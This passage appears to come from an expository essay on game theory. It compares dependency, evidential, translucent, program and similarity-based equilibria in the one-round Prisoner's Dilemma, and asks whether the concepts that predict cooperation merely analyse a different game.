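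A theory that permits so many outcomes predicts little and gives players little guidance. Ordinary game theory has the same problem in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where patient players can reach almost any of these payoffs in a Nash equilibrium. But the one-round game has only one Nash equilibrium, while the newer concepts allow many outcomes even there.

Another reply is to add a rule for choosing among equilibria. Spohn and his colleagues point out that if players must choose a dependency equilibrium that no other improves on for everyone, the symmetric players of a Prisoner's Dilemma have to cooperate. But the rule doesn't exclude any division of the money in the ultimatum game. Spohn and his colleagues concede that the problem of choosing looks even more pressing for their concept than for Nash's.

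The 2025 paper takes a third approach and restricts which players' choices can be linked. It uses a graph with a point for each player and a line between players whose choices may depend on each other. With no lines, the players choose independently, as in a Nash equilibrium, and with every possible line, the concept comes close to Spohn's. Graphs in between produce smaller sets of equilibria.

Much of the excess arises because Spohn's definition allows any beliefs about unplayed acts that would make an outcome stable. Two exact copies can be in a dependency equilibrium of mutual defection only if each believes that her copy would still have defected had she cooperated, which is false on an evidential view. Meulemans and colleagues note that the distribution in a dependency equilibrium need not match how the agents behave.

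### Do they merely analyse a different game?

A critic can say that most of these results are not about the one-round Prisoner's Dilemma at all. In that game neither player learns anything about the other's choice before acting. The concepts differ in whether they respect this:

| Concept | What a player chooses | What changes if she switches to defection |
|---|---|---|
| Superrationality | One strategy for everyone in her position | Everyone else's strategy, in her reasoning |
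| Dependency equilibrium | An act | What she expects of the other player, according to a shared distribution |
| Evidential equilibrium | A strategy | What she expects of the other player, according to her own projection function |
| Translucent equilibrium | A strategy | The other player may notice and defect |
| Program equilibrium | A program | The other program reads a different text |
| Similarity-based equilibrium | A policy for responding to scores | The score that the other player sees |

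In the last three rows, her switch can cause the other player to act differently. Game theorists would normally include the noticing, the reading or the score in the description of the game. Nash's rule then applies unchanged, and a CDT agent can accept the analysis. Oesterheld describes two cooperating FairBots as a Nash equilibrium of the program game. When one player considers a new program, she holds the other player's program fixed and only its output changes, just as a player of the repeated game holds a grim trigger fixed.

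For programs and similarity scores, the natural reply is to agree that the game has changed and ask which game the agents are really playing. If others can read an agent's code, this affects the agent's payoff, and a two-by-two payoff table leaves out that important fact. The reply works less well for translucent players in an anonymous experiment, because they play the original game with beliefs that would be right for a different one.

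The criticism doesn't apply to the first three rows, where the acts, payoffs and players' information are the same as in the original game. Spohn and his colleagues count this as an advantage over attempts to justify cooperation by adding rounds, punishments or binding agreements. These concepts change the counterfactual rule instead, so a critic has to argue about that rule directly.

Enlarging the game doesn't settle the argument about the rule either. In the program game, both players submitting a program that always defects is also a Nash equilibrium, since nobody can get more than 1 against that program. Suppose two designers with the same training are each choosing between that program and FairBot. A designer who holds the other's program fixed at "always defect" gets 1 whichever she submits, so she has no reason to switch to FairBot. If she instead expects the other to reach the same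 decision, she submits FairBot, because she gets 2 when both submit it and 1 when both always defect.
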